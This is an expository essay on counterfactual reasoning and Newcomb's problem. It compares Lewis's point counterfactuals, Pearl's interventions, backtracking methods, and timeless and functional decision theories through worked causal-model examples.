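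Lewis's ranking puts the departure from actual history wherever it least reduces similarity to the actual world. When a person's choice has many independent supports, that may be some time before the choice, so we can't rely on the ranking to keep the past fixed until just before the choice in every case.

We also cannot avoid the problem by changing the moment of choice and running the laws in both directions from there, as Bennett once proposed. Pruss considers an egg that has smashed on the floor. If we move the largest piece of shell a quarter of an inch, leave everything else at that moment alone and run the laws backwards, the pieces never reassemble into an egg. We would then have to say that if that piece had been a quarter of an inch away, it would not have come from an egg.

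Elga and Pruss undermine Lewis's explanation of why we keep the past, but they don't show that keeping it is wrong. We can still return to the simple recipe and stipulate that the past stays the same up to the transition period. This gives up Lewis's hope of explaining the difference between past and future, but the recipe can handle antecedents about a choice at a known time.

### Pearl's three steps

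The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to Lewis's "elusive" miracles and replaced them with small operations on equations. His method needs no ranking of worlds. It applies to a structural causal model, such as the one of Jim and Jack, and it has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what actually happened to work out the background conditions.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the variable in the antecedent with the value we are supposing.
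3. **Prediction.** Keep the background conditions from the first step and solve the altered equations.

An example from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, has three variables and a background condition for each:

X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Z := X + Y + U_Z

In an equation written with :=, the causes are on the right and the effect is on the left. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would have happened if Y had been 3?

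For abduction, we solve for the background conditions and get U_X = 1, U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1, and U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. For action, we replace the equation for Y with Y := 3. For prediction, we find that X is still 1, because nothing in its equation has changed, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

| | U_X | U_Y | U_Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Had Y been 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

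In the bottom row, X + U_Y is still 2 although Y is 3, so the equation for Y no longer holds. This violation is the model's equivalent of the small miracle. (If we kept all the equations and changed the background conditions instead, X and Z could have different values.) An intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, so changing Y changes Z, which Y helps cause, but not X, which is a cause of Y.

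Abduction ties the answer to the case we observed. Suppose we had observed nothing and knew only that the background conditions are independent and vary around 0 to the same extent. If we then set Y to 3, X would be 0 on average and Z would be 3 on average, but either could be far from its average. If we instead learned that Y was 3 without setting it, we would expect X to be 1.5 and Z to be 4.5, since a high Y is a sign of a high X. The counterfactual differs from both because it concerns a case in which we know that X was 1, and its answer is certain.

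We can treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. Let K be 1 if, when the predictor makes its prediction, you are the kind of person who will take only B2, and 0 if you are not. Let P be 1 if the predictor expects you to take only B2, let C be 1 if you do take only B2, and let W be your winnings. With a perfect predictor, the equations are

P := K

C := K

W := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − C)

For the woman who took only B2 and found the million, C = 1 and W = 1,000,000, so K and P are both 1. To find what she would have won by taking both boxes, we replace the equation for C with C := 0. K and P stay at 1, and W becomes 1,001,000. As Leong's definition requires, she is still the kind of person who takes one box, and the predictor still expected her to take one, but she takes two. In the Prediction Problem, the last equation becomes W := 1,000 + 999,000 × P. It no longer includes C, so replacing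 the equation for C doesn't change what Alpha pays.

Elga's egg example does not undermine Pearl's method, because the modeller chooses the direction of the equations from the start. But the modeller has to assume that a choice does not cause earlier predictions, whereas Lewis was trying to explain facts of that kind. Pearl's method also works only for variables included in the model.

### Expected utility from counterfactuals

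An agent who is still deciding doesn't know what the predictor did, and so has to weigh the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the standard method to a letter that Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it and published it in 1978. They began from the thought that a person facing a major decision should ask, about each act, what would happen if they performed it. In the notation of the berry example, their rule is to choose the option X with the greatest

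EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(X > O).

The rule for the berries used Cr(O/X), your confidence in the outcome given that you do X. Gibbard and Harper replaced it with your confidence that the outcome would come about if you did X. The two differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Gibbard and Harper called the quantity calculated from Cr(O/X) an act's "value", meaning how welcome the news of the act would be, and called their own quantity "utility".

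Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the rule assumes each act has a definite outcome that would result from it. Suppose someone charges you $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "if I bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I bet, I would lose $100" is true. You should then have no confidence in either, so the sum comes to zero and the rule allows you to take the bet anyway. Lewis avoided this by asking what the chances of the outcomes would be. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this refinement, because the prediction and the choice together determine the payout.

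Let p be your confidence that the predictor expects you to take only B2, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. On the point reading, the prediction would be the same whichever choice you made, so the same p appears in both calculations:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever the probability p that the million is there. If p is 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. If p is 0.01, the expected payoffs are $10,000 and $11,000. By contrast, the rule that uses Cr(O/X), with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

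For Alpha's levers, let p be your confidence that Alpha has predicted "left". Then

EU(left) = EU(right) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 999,000p + 1,000.

The two levers have the same expected value, again whatever p is. A causal decision theorist therefore has no reason to prefer the left lever, even though everyone who pulled it got a million dollars and everyone who pulled the right one got a thousand.

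These results depend on the point reading as well as on the formula. Before choosing, you may be inclined to accept both "if I took one box, I would get a million" and "if I took both, I would get just a thousand". According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper hold that the one about the choice you will not make is false, because we must not read it as backtracking. If you are going to take one box and the predictor has foreseen it, the million is already there, so you would get $1,001,000 by taking both.

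Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula can recommend one-boxing. He thinks that to trust the predictor as much as the problem requires, you must believe that it is right in all the nearby possible worlds as well as in the actual one. If it is, then in the nearest world where you take both boxes, the predictor foresaw this and left B2 empty, so the formula gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

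A two-boxer who follows Lewis can answer that Dorst uses a different idea of nearness. If you are in fact going to take one box, the nearest world in which you take both contains a small miracle after the prediction, and in that world the predictor is wrong. The predictor's record in worlds without miracles is irrelevant. This answer seems right, but a two-boxer who gives it concedes that the formula favours two-boxing only if we have already adopted the point reading.

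Dorst also gives an example of what "keeping the past" can't include. If you go to the zoo today, then a year ago you were a year away from going to the zoo, and if you stay at home, you weren't. Gibbard and Harper count a state as causally independent of your choice only if it would hold on both acts or on neither. By that test, last year's state depends causally on what you do today, which is absurd. The example doesn't count against Lewis's claim, because he limits it to propositions that are entirely about an earlier time. As with Alpha, these include what the predictor expected but not whether the prediction was right.

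The usual complaint about two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Gibbard and Harper reply that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will be richly rewarded. Lewis quotes this with approval in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981) and suggests the word "pre-rewarded" to make clear that the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that causal decision theorists can advise people to cultivate, before the prediction, a disposition to one-box, while still holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. Leong sees an inconsistency in counting the $1,000 that two-boxers gain by their decision but not the million they lose by being the kind of agent they are. On the point reading, only the $1,000 counts because only the decision varies between the options. That will not satisfy a critic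 who thinks the agent should vary too.

### When changing only the choice is enough

Few decisions involve a predictor. In most problems, we could alter the agent so that the other act came naturally, and nothing else in the problem would be different. Suppose a careless man left home without an umbrella and got wet. If we change only his choice, he is as careless as ever but takes the umbrella. If we make him a more careful man, he takes the umbrella because he is careful. The weather is the same in both cases, so he stays dry either way. Leong suggests that this agreement is the only reason we care about point counterfactuals.

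Lewis gives a more practical reason for keeping the past. To work out how history would have had to go for the man to take his umbrella without any miracle, we would need to know far more than we do about his brain, his upbringing and everything that influenced them. If we keep the past, we can use whatever we know about it and reason forward from the choice. When both readings lead to the same result, the point reading gets there with much less work. (Bets on the past or on the laws themselves are an exception, and a later section discusses them.)

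The readings can disagree when what the agent is like affects the outcome other than through the act. The man's carelessness affects whether he gets wet only through the umbrella. In Newcomb's problem, K affects W through both the choice and the prediction. In the Prediction Problem, K affects W only through the prediction, so the point reading leaves out everything the agent's make-up contributes to the payout.

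A second route doesn't require a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who think alike and must each decide whether to cooperate without contacting the other. If we change only one player's choice, the other's stays the same, but if we change their shared way of thinking, both choices may change. The encyclopedia also mentions medical cases in which an illness and a habit have a common cause. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for some harmless food and also makes them ill. If a man who eats the food had never wanted it because he lacked the gene, he would be healthy. If we change only his choice, he skips the food but is still ill. The point reading seems to give the better advice here, since skipping the food won't remove the gene.

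## Timeless counterfactuals, which change the agent along with the choice

We already constructed a timeless counterfactual when we imagined the man without the gene, and so without any taste for the food. In Leong's version, an agent with a different way of making decisions faces the same situation, and everything that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the rules of the game and the weather, stays the same.

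If the woman who took only B2 and found the million had been the kind of person who takes both boxes, a perfect predictor would have noticed this a week earlier and left B2 empty. In the equations we used for the point reading, K stands for the kind of person she is and settles both her choice C and the prediction P. We now change K from 1 to 0 instead of replacing the equation for C. C and P then both become 0, and her winnings are $1,000 rather than $1,001,000. Similarly, someone who pulled Alpha's left lever and got the million would have got $1,000 if they had been someone who pulls right.

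### A predictor that sometimes errs

In another version of the Prediction Problem, Alpha recognises everyone who will pull the left lever but only 90 percent of those who will pull the right one. To keep the example deterministic, Leong imagines a roll of a ten-sided die, with Alpha mistaking a right-puller for a left-puller only if it lands on ten. Let K be 1 if the person pulls left and 0 if they pull right, and let D be 1 if the die lands on ten and 0 otherwise. Alpha predicts "left" if either K or D is 1.

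A timeless counterfactual changes K and leaves the die alone, because the die doesn't depend on the agent. Suppose a woman pulls left and the die lands on four. If she had been someone who pulls right, Alpha would have known it, and she would have received $1,000. If the die had landed on ten, she would have received the million either way. Someone who doesn't know how the die will land can average over its ten sides:

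EU(left) = 1,000,000

EU(right) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 900 + 100,000 = 100,900

The left lever is therefore worth $899,100 more. On the point reading, the levers are still worth the same.

The rules allow four combinations of die, lever and prediction. For each, the table shows the result of changing only the lever and the result of changing the agent.

| What happened | Only the lever changes | The agent changes |
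|---|---|---|
| 1–9, pulls left, Alpha predicts "left" | 1–9, right, "left": $1,000,000 (breaks the rules) | 1–9, right, "right": $1,000 |
| 1–9, pulls right, Alpha predicts "right" | 1–9, left, "right": $1,000 (breaks the rules) | 1–9, left, "left": $1,000,000 |
| 10, pulls left, Alpha predicts "left" | 10, right, "left": $1,000,000 | the same |
| 10, pulls right, Alpha predicts "left" | 10, left, "left": $1,000,000 | the same |

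The point reading therefore admits two combinations that the timeless reading excludes. In both, Alpha is wrong although the die did not land on ten. Leong mentions another, in which the die lands on ten, the agent pulls right and Alpha predicts "right". This breaks the rules, because Alpha predicts "left" for everybody when the die lands on ten. But we can't reach it by changing only the lever, since we would have to start from a history that had already broken the rules.

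Leong no longer endorses the main conclusion of the 2018 post, that the Prediction Problem supports taking one box and adopting a theory of decision based on timeless counterfactuals. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes the post as slightly embarrassing, though Leong still thinks the problem shows why people should allow for their uncertainty about which theory is right. If you think there is even a small chance that the timeless reading is the right guide, you have a reason to pull left, since you lose nothing by it on the point reading. The 2018 post had considered much the same reasoning but set it aside as a way to win without understanding why. The reasoning is less simple in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box costs $1,000 on the point reading. Leong still prefers consistent histories, and the later post is also based on that preference.

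The 2018 post also describes a person who usually follows the timeless approach but does the opposite when a ten-sided die lands on ten and puts them in a contrary mood. Alpha foresees the mood. Suppose the die lands on ten and the person pulls right, receiving $1,000. To imagine them pulling left without violating the laws of nature, we could suppose either that the die landed differently or that the person was immune to such moods. Alpha would have foreseen either, so the person would have received the million in both cases. But if Alpha could foresee only one of them, we would have to say whether we were changing the die roll or the person.

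### Keeping the equations and changing the background

Von Kügelgen and colleagues supplied the first general method for calculating backtracking counterfactuals in causal models. Their method keeps every equation and lets the background conditions differ, whereas Pearl's three steps replace an equation and keep the background conditions.

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. We can work out what would have happened if A had not shot by intervening or by backtracking. If we intervene on A, perhaps by supposing that the rifle jammed, the captain still signals, B still shoots, and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, everyone follows orders as before, so A holds fire only because the captain gave no signal, and the captain gave none because the court never ordered the execution.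 B doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives. The court's order is the only background condition in this model, so there is only one way to backtrack.

Most events have more than one cause. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from Kent Bach about someone who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. It sounds true that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But the time he gets up is his bedtime plus the hours he sleeps, so he could also have got up at six by going to bed at midnight and sleeping for six hours. We choose the earlier bedtime because we know he is obsessive about getting eight hours, and we couldn't have learned that from the arithmetic.

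Our numerical model has the same structure. X is U_X, Y is X + U_Y, and Z is X + Y + U_Z. If Y had been 3 instead of 2, at least one of U_X and U_Y would have been larger.

| | U_X | U_Y | U_Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| We raise only U_Y | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| We raise only U_X | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| We raise both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

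Every row obeys all three equations. Z is larger when we raise U_X because X contributes to Z directly as well as through Y. There are infinitely many other solutions, since U_X can have any value as long as U_Y is 3 − U_X. U_Z can change too, but it doesn't have to. In every case, Z is 3 + U_X + U_Z.

Raising only U_Y gives the same X and Z as the intervention did, because U_Y affects the rest of the model only through Y. Backtracking therefore gives a different result only if we change a cause of Y that also affects other variables other than through Y. In Newcomb's problem, K is such a cause, since it influences the prediction as well as the choice.

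### Choosing which cause to change

An intervention on Y tells us exactly what to do with the rest of the model, but if we backtrack we also have to say which background conditions would have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues represent this further choice with a probability distribution that they call the backtracking conditional. For each way the background conditions could actually be, it says how probable each alternative set of background conditions is. We write this as

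P_B(u* | u),

where u stands for the actual background conditions and u* for the alternative ones. To answer a question, we combine this distribution with what we know about u, keep only the pairs (u, u*) that fit both what happened and what we are supposing, and use the equations to work out the rest from u*.

In our example we know u exactly, so we only need to divide an increase of 1 between U_X and U_Y. Suppose that the alternative values of each background condition follow a bell curve centred on its actual value. Let the variances be σ²_X, σ²_Y and σ²_Z, where a larger variance means that the condition could more easily have been different. If U_X increases by a, then U_Y has to increase by 1 − a, and the most probable division is the one that minimises

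a²/σ²_X + (1 − a)²/σ²_Y.

The minimum is at a = r/(1 + r), where r = σ²_X/σ²_Y. On average, X is then 1 + r/(1 + r) and Z is 3 + r/(1 + r). If the variances are equal, r is 1 and the average Z is 3.5. If U_X could hardly have been different, r is close to 0 and the average Z is close to 3. If U_Y could hardly have been different, r is very large and the average Z is close to 4.

These are averages, whereas the intervention gave exactly 3. If all three variances are 1, Z has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1.5. We know everything about what actually happened, so the remaining uncertainty is about which alternative we mean.

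The distribution should reflect how the background conditions really could have varied, but the model doesn't determine this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some reasonable requirements, for example that the actual conditions should be the most probable alternative and that the distribution should treat the two histories symmetrically. They also allow us to ignore what happened and draw the alternative conditions from the same distribution as the original ones. In our model, the averages are then what we would expect after learning that Y was 3 in a new case, so we are no longer asking about the case we observed. Between these extremes, we can weigh closeness to the actual conditions against how probable the alternatives were to begin with.

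Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can't foresee a last-minute whim that makes a person do the opposite of what they normally would. Let S be 1 if the whim occurs and 0 if it doesn't. P still equals K, but C equals K only when S is 0. For the woman who took one box, K was 1 and S was 0. She would have received $1,000 by taking both boxes if K had been 0, but $1,001,000 if S had been 1 instead. The second amount is the answer we got on the point reading, and no equation has failed.

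So a one-boxer must insist that the imagined history obey the laws and also say, as Leong's definition does, that the agent's general make-up is what changes. If q is the probability that a whim was responsible, taking both boxes would have given her 1,000 + 1,000,000q on average, which is more than her actual million only if q is greater than 0.999.

Suppose we ask what the woman would have received if she had taken both boxes after the predictor expected her to take one. In the original model, which has no whims, this question has no backtracking answer, because no value of K makes C equal to 0 and P equal to 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues deal with such cases by adding a switch to each equation. When the switch is off, the equation works normally, and when it is on, the variable takes whatever value we choose. We then assign probabilities to the switches as well as to the background conditions.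 An intervention is the special case in which we turn on one switch and keep the background conditions fixed. The point reading is therefore also a choice about what could have been different, but that choice is built into the method of intervention.

### Horgan's argument for taking one box

In 1981, Terence Horgan used a backtracking reading to argue for taking only B2. Fischer (2001) outlines the argument in a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel. Horgan accepted Lewis's distinction between standard and special ways of reading counterfactuals, but he thought Newcomb's problem was one of the special settings in which we should let the past vary. On that reading, the predictor would have foreseen whichever choice you made, so you would get $1,000 if you took both boxes and $1 million if you took only B2. Lewis thought the standard reading was appropriate here too, and Fischer doubts that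 either could decisively refute the other.

Horgan had a reason for thinking this setting was special. According to *against newcomb* (2025), a blog post about his essays, he relied on act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge you have without using evidence about what you will do. If the predictor is perfect, you know the prediction will match your choice even before you have any idea what you will choose. If you start deliberating with this knowledge, you may ignore the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, which leaves only $1,000 for taking both boxes and $1 million for taking one.

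Horgan later gave a version of the one-boxing argument that doesn't need counterfactuals. You have the power to take both boxes and the power to take only B2. You know, independently of your choice, that the prediction will be right, so you have no power to make it wrong. You therefore have the power to take only B2 and get a million, or to take both and get $1,000, but not to take both and get $1,001,000. Horgan also gave a corresponding argument for taking both boxes. If the million is in B2, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way, you get the better outcome by taking both boxes. The two arguments differ in which facts they hold fixed to determine what is in your power, just as the two readings differ in which facts they hold fixed to determine what would have happened.

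*Against Newcomb* objects that nobody can have the knowledge that Horgan describes. To know that you will do what the predictor expected, you would have to know what it expected and what you will do, and the second depends on your act. But you can know that two things match without knowing either of them. If a thermometer has been right a thousand times, you can be confident that its next reading will match the temperature, even if you don't yet know either one.

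The post replies that such confidence requires a mechanism connecting the prediction to the act. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no decision to make, and if your deliberation still settles the act, you can't be sure the prediction will match it. This reply leaves out the possibility that the predictor foresees your deliberation, as Leong imagines Alpha doing.

In *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan traces Newcomb's problem to standards of rationality that all belong to our ordinary concept of practical reason but sometimes conflict. Here, maximising expected utility conflicts with choosing an act that is better whatever the boxes contain. Horgan still finds it reasonable to disregard the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, but not irrational to count them, so he does not settle the problem in favour of one-boxing.

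### Can a two-boxer accept these counterfactuals?

Most people in this debate have assumed that anyone who accepts Horgan's counterfactuals must take one box. Fischer argued in *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994) that this is wrong, at least if the predictor could make a mistake but never does. He restates the argument in *Newcomb's Problem* (2001). You can only do things that extend the actual past, so only worlds with that past are relevant to your decision. B2 has the same contents in all the worlds you can bring about, so whether or not it holds the million, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. You should therefore take both, even if B2 would have been empty had you done so.

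In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) replied that these claims are inconsistent. Suppose you can take either option. If a certain world would be actual if you took one of them, then surely you can bring about that world by taking that option. According to the backtracking counterfactuals, if you took only B2, the actual world would be one where B2 contains the million, and if you took both boxes, it would be one where B2 is empty. So you can bring about a world of either kind. But Fischer says that only worlds with the actual past are open to you, and B2 has the same content in all of those.

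Fischer rejects the inference from "this world would be actual if I did it" to "I can bring about this world". He imagines someone who had a traumatic experience with a snake as a child and now can't bring himself to pick one up. If he chose to pick up a snake, that would show the experience had never happened. It doesn't follow that he can now bring about a world in which it never happened. For Fischer, the worlds that make a counterfactual true are the closest ones in which the agent acts. The worlds an agent can bring about are those that continue the actual past, and these may be different worlds.

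The snake is not a good counterexample to Carlson, because his principle is about options that the agent has, and this man is unable to pick up the snake. Fischer's distinction depends instead on the idea that the future branches from a single past, and that nobody today can bring about a world in which John F. Kennedy was not assassinated in 1963. Carlson also argues that, on this view, the worlds open to you would depend on which option you choose. Fischer uses the same distinction to reply that a different choice might have come with different worlds open to you, but that this doesn't add any to the worlds open to you now.

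This makes Fischer's position consistent but his advice rather strange. Suppose the million is in B2 and you are about to take only B2. Fischer says you can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that if you did take both boxes, you would get $1,000. If you accept both statements, it isn't clear why what you can get should matter more than what you would get. A two-boxer who denies the backtracking counterfactual, as Lewis does, doesn't have this problem.

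Fischer gives different advice if the predictor is infallible, or wrong in no possible world. Only the option it predicted then continues the actual past, so that is the only thing you can do, although you don't know which option it is. The argument that taking both boxes is better whatever B2 contains no longer works, because you have only one option for any given contents of B2. Fischer instead compares the world in which you take only B2 with the world in which you take both boxes, and recommends taking only B2. These worlds have different pasts, so this is in effect a timeless comparison.

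Sobel objected that an agent who knows that only one option is possible has nothing to decide. If you know that one of two doors is sealed, but not which one, you can wonder which door you will leave by, but you can't deliberate about it. He added that, on Fischer's principles, whatever you do should count as rational, since it is the only thing you could have done. Fischer replies that you can make a choice even when only one option is open to you. Since you don't know which door is sealed, you can still use what you do know to compare your reasons for choosing each. This seems right about deliberation, but it lets an agent give weight to a world that may be out of reach, which Fischer's argument for taking both boxes did not allow.

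### The objection that this is backward causation

The predictor decided what to put in B2 a week before the woman made her choice. If B2's contents would have been different had she chosen differently, her choice may seem to cause something in the past.

*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* answers this by separating how we construct an alternative history from what happens in it. We start with the changed choice, see that the woman as she actually was would not have made it, and so change what she was like beforehand. We work from later events to earlier ones only when constructing the history. In the resulting history, she is disposed to take both boxes, the predictor detects this and leaves B2 empty, and a week later she takes both. Every cause comes before its effect, as in the actual history.

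For the same reason, Leong thinks it is misleading to say "if I made a different choice, the past would be different". It is clearer to say that a version of you who would have chosen differently belongs to a history with a different past. But this reply shows only that a one-boxer need not believe in backward causation. Leong also admits that the case for editing the past relies on an unclear notion of counterfactuals, and doesn't claim to have a complete theory of them.

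Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a result that helps Leong here. Two causal models give the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they give the same values for every setting of the background conditions, even if the causes run in different directions. Suppose the woman's make-up determines both the prediction and the choice, or the prediction somehow determines the choice, or the choice somehow determines the earlier prediction. With a perfect predictor, the prediction matches the choice in all three models, so in each of them the predictor would have expected two boxes if she had taken two. We therefore can't infer from this counterfactual that her choice caused the prediction. But a two-boxer can also use the result, because it means we can't learn from backtracking counterfactuals what a choice would bring about.

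Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare the choice at the boxes to a golfer's follow-through. The ball has already left the club, so the follow-through can't affect it, but a golfer can't perform the first part of the swing properly without following through. They imagine an injured golfer who reasons that the ball has already been hit well or badly, so it is always better to stop the swing after contact and spare her shoulder, but who then hits one bad shot after another. In their view, a rational person's choice belongs with her earlier psychological states in the same way. Her make-up causes both the choice and the prediction, and she should treat the whole process as a unit. They limit this to predictors whose success is no accident, and agree that you should take both boxes if the predictor has merely been lucky.

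However, before she begins her swing, the golfer already intends to stop after contact, and that intention makes her hit the ball badly. If a sudden pain stopped her only after contact, the shot would be as good as if she had followed through. A two-boxer can say that the golfer shows why you should form the right intention before the predictor examines you, which causal decision theorists already accept. The analogy is less helpful to someone who first thinks about the problem when the boxes are on the table.

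The objection is harder to answer if we define causation in terms of counterfactuals. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, offer a definition that works with any theory of counterfactuals, including those that allow backtracking. Roughly, A is a cause of B if:

1. A and B both happened.
2. There is some true fact such that, if A had not happened and that fact had still been true, B would not have happened.
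3. A contains nothing unnecessary.

We have to say in advance which facts we may hold fixed in the second condition.

They apply the definition to a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Most people say that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's wasn't. The definition gives the same answer if we don't backtrack. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then without Suzy's throw the bottle would have survived. We can't do the same for Billy by holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, because it hit.

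Now suppose one background condition determines whether Suzy and Billy each throw, and in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy hadn't thrown, so his throw counts as a cause even though his rock never touched the bottle. If we also hold the actual background condition fixed, his throw no longer counts as a cause. We can allow limited backtracking by fixing only some of the earlier variables.

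The definition has the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a man takes both boxes and finds B2 empty. If we let his make-up vary, the predictor would have expected one box if he had taken one, so taking both counts as a cause of the earlier prediction, which it doesn't if we hold his make-up fixed. But when his make-up varies, his choice is a cause only in the sense in which Billy's throw broke the bottle, and few people would want to call that causation. Leong is willing to let others do so, and would concede that backward causation exists if it requires only a different past in the alternative history, but would ask why it should matter. Whatever we call it, a causal decision theorist would still object that by the time the man reaches for the boxes, nothing he does can put the million in B2.

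## Changing the action, the agent's make-up or the agent's algorithm

A timeless counterfactual starts from a different agent. To make the agent different, we could imagine changing its action, the brain or circuitry that produces the action, or the computation that the brain or circuitry carries out, which something else might carry out too. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, asked which of these we should imagine changing when we work out what an agent could do and what would follow.

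Salamon used Pearl's interventions, but on networks that don't give each variable an equation. Each variable instead has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. A reader of her post objected that this omits abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. The omission matters less for an agent that is still deciding, since there is no actual choice yet to start from.

### Three places to intervene

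We can intervene on the action itself, using what we can call the action graph. The agent could then take any of the possible actions. What would happen under each one depends on its effects, and everything the action doesn't cause keeps the same probability. This is the point reading, and an agent that decides this way is a causal decision theorist.

On the make-up graph, we intervene on what Salamon calls the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between what it senses and what it does. The agent could have any of several kinds of circuitry. The consequences of having a given kind include the action it produces and its other physical effects, such as the result of a brain scan.

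The algorithm graph adds a variable for the output of the agent's computation, and we intervene on that variable. The computation could have any of several outputs, and what would happen under each output includes its effects wherever something carries out the same computation or accurately predicts it.

An intervention cuts a variable off from its own causes. On each graph, the agent therefore treats the variable it sets as unrelated to everything except that variable's effects. This leads to different choices in the following cases.

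| | Action | Make-up | Output of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor scans your brain and fills B2 accordingly | Take both boxes | Take only B2 | Take only B2 |
| A distant agent carries out the same computation as you | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| A predictor looks only at a dot on your forehead | Take both boxes | Take both boxes, unless your make-up influenced the predictor's rule | Take both boxes, unless the rule depends on your algorithm's output |

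The first row is Newcomb's problem. The action graph gives the point answer, and the make-up graph gives the timeless one because the scan is an effect of your make-up. The algorithm graph also gives the timeless answer, but for a different reason. Let F be 1 if your computation's output is "take only B2" and 0 otherwise. If the predictor has correctly worked through that computation, then C := F and P := F, so the choice and the prediction change together.

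The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If we change only your action, defecting earns you $1,000 more whatever the other player does, just as taking both boxes did on the point reading of Newcomb's problem.

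Changing your make-up gives the same result, because your circuitry has no effect on circuitry light years away. This holds even if one factory built you both, since the intervention overrides the factory's influence on your make-up. But if we change the output of the computation, both of you make the new choice, so you get $1,000,000 if you cooperate and $1,000 if you defect.

In the forehead dot case, from another comment on Salamon's post, everyone with a red dot has had a disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question, and everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes. The predictor fills B2 only for people with red dots, and your dot is blue. The commenter thought you should take both boxes on any of these approaches, because your decision has no effect on the dot.

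That is right if we change only the action. It is also right if we change your make-up, as long as the dot isn't an effect of your make-up and the predictor would have used the same rule anyway. But someone in the same discussion pointed out that the predictor may have learned its rule from earlier players. Suppose some of them had circuitry copied from yours. If we change your circuitry before the copying so that you take one box, people with blue dots will have taken one box too, and the predictor will have learned to fill B2 for them. You should then take one box. On the algorithm graph, this holds even if nobody copied you, as long as the earlier players carried out the same computation or the predictor worked through it when choosing a rule.

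Salamon's use of "timeless" is narrower than Leong's because she applied it only to the algorithm graph, where the computation stays the same and only its output differs. Leong lets the whole agent vary, so the woman who took one box might have had a different brain or a different way of deciding. The two versions give the same payout when the predictor scans her brain, but they could give different payouts in the dot case. There, in the most natural history where the agent takes one box, the agent may have the disorder, and with it a red dot and a full box. Leong's definition leaves open whether the dot is part of what the agent is like.

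### Two calculators and a copied mind

The case for giving a computation its own variable doesn't depend on decisions. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them completely and know that they work. Someone trustworthy has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked out which, so you give each answer a 50 percent chance of appearing on either screen.

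In an ordinary causal network, the two screens are independent once you know the full physical state of both machines. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a bet that pays $100 if this happens would be worth $25. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. To get the right probability, we have to add a variable for the answer to 678 × 987 and connect it to both screens.

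One reader of Salamon's post disliked abstract computations that aren't located anywhere. The reader thought we should compare the two physical processes directly, as we do with two plants that look alike, without saying that both are copies of an ideal plant. In Yudkowsky's account, the extra variable stands for our uncertainty about the answer to a multiplication, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He does not claim that the answer itself physically changes what a screen displays.

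The same analysis applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy him, put the copy through the experiment, and fill B2 if the copy takes only B2. At eight the original Andy chooses. As with the two calculators, an onlooker can infer Andy's choice from his copy's, and vice versa.

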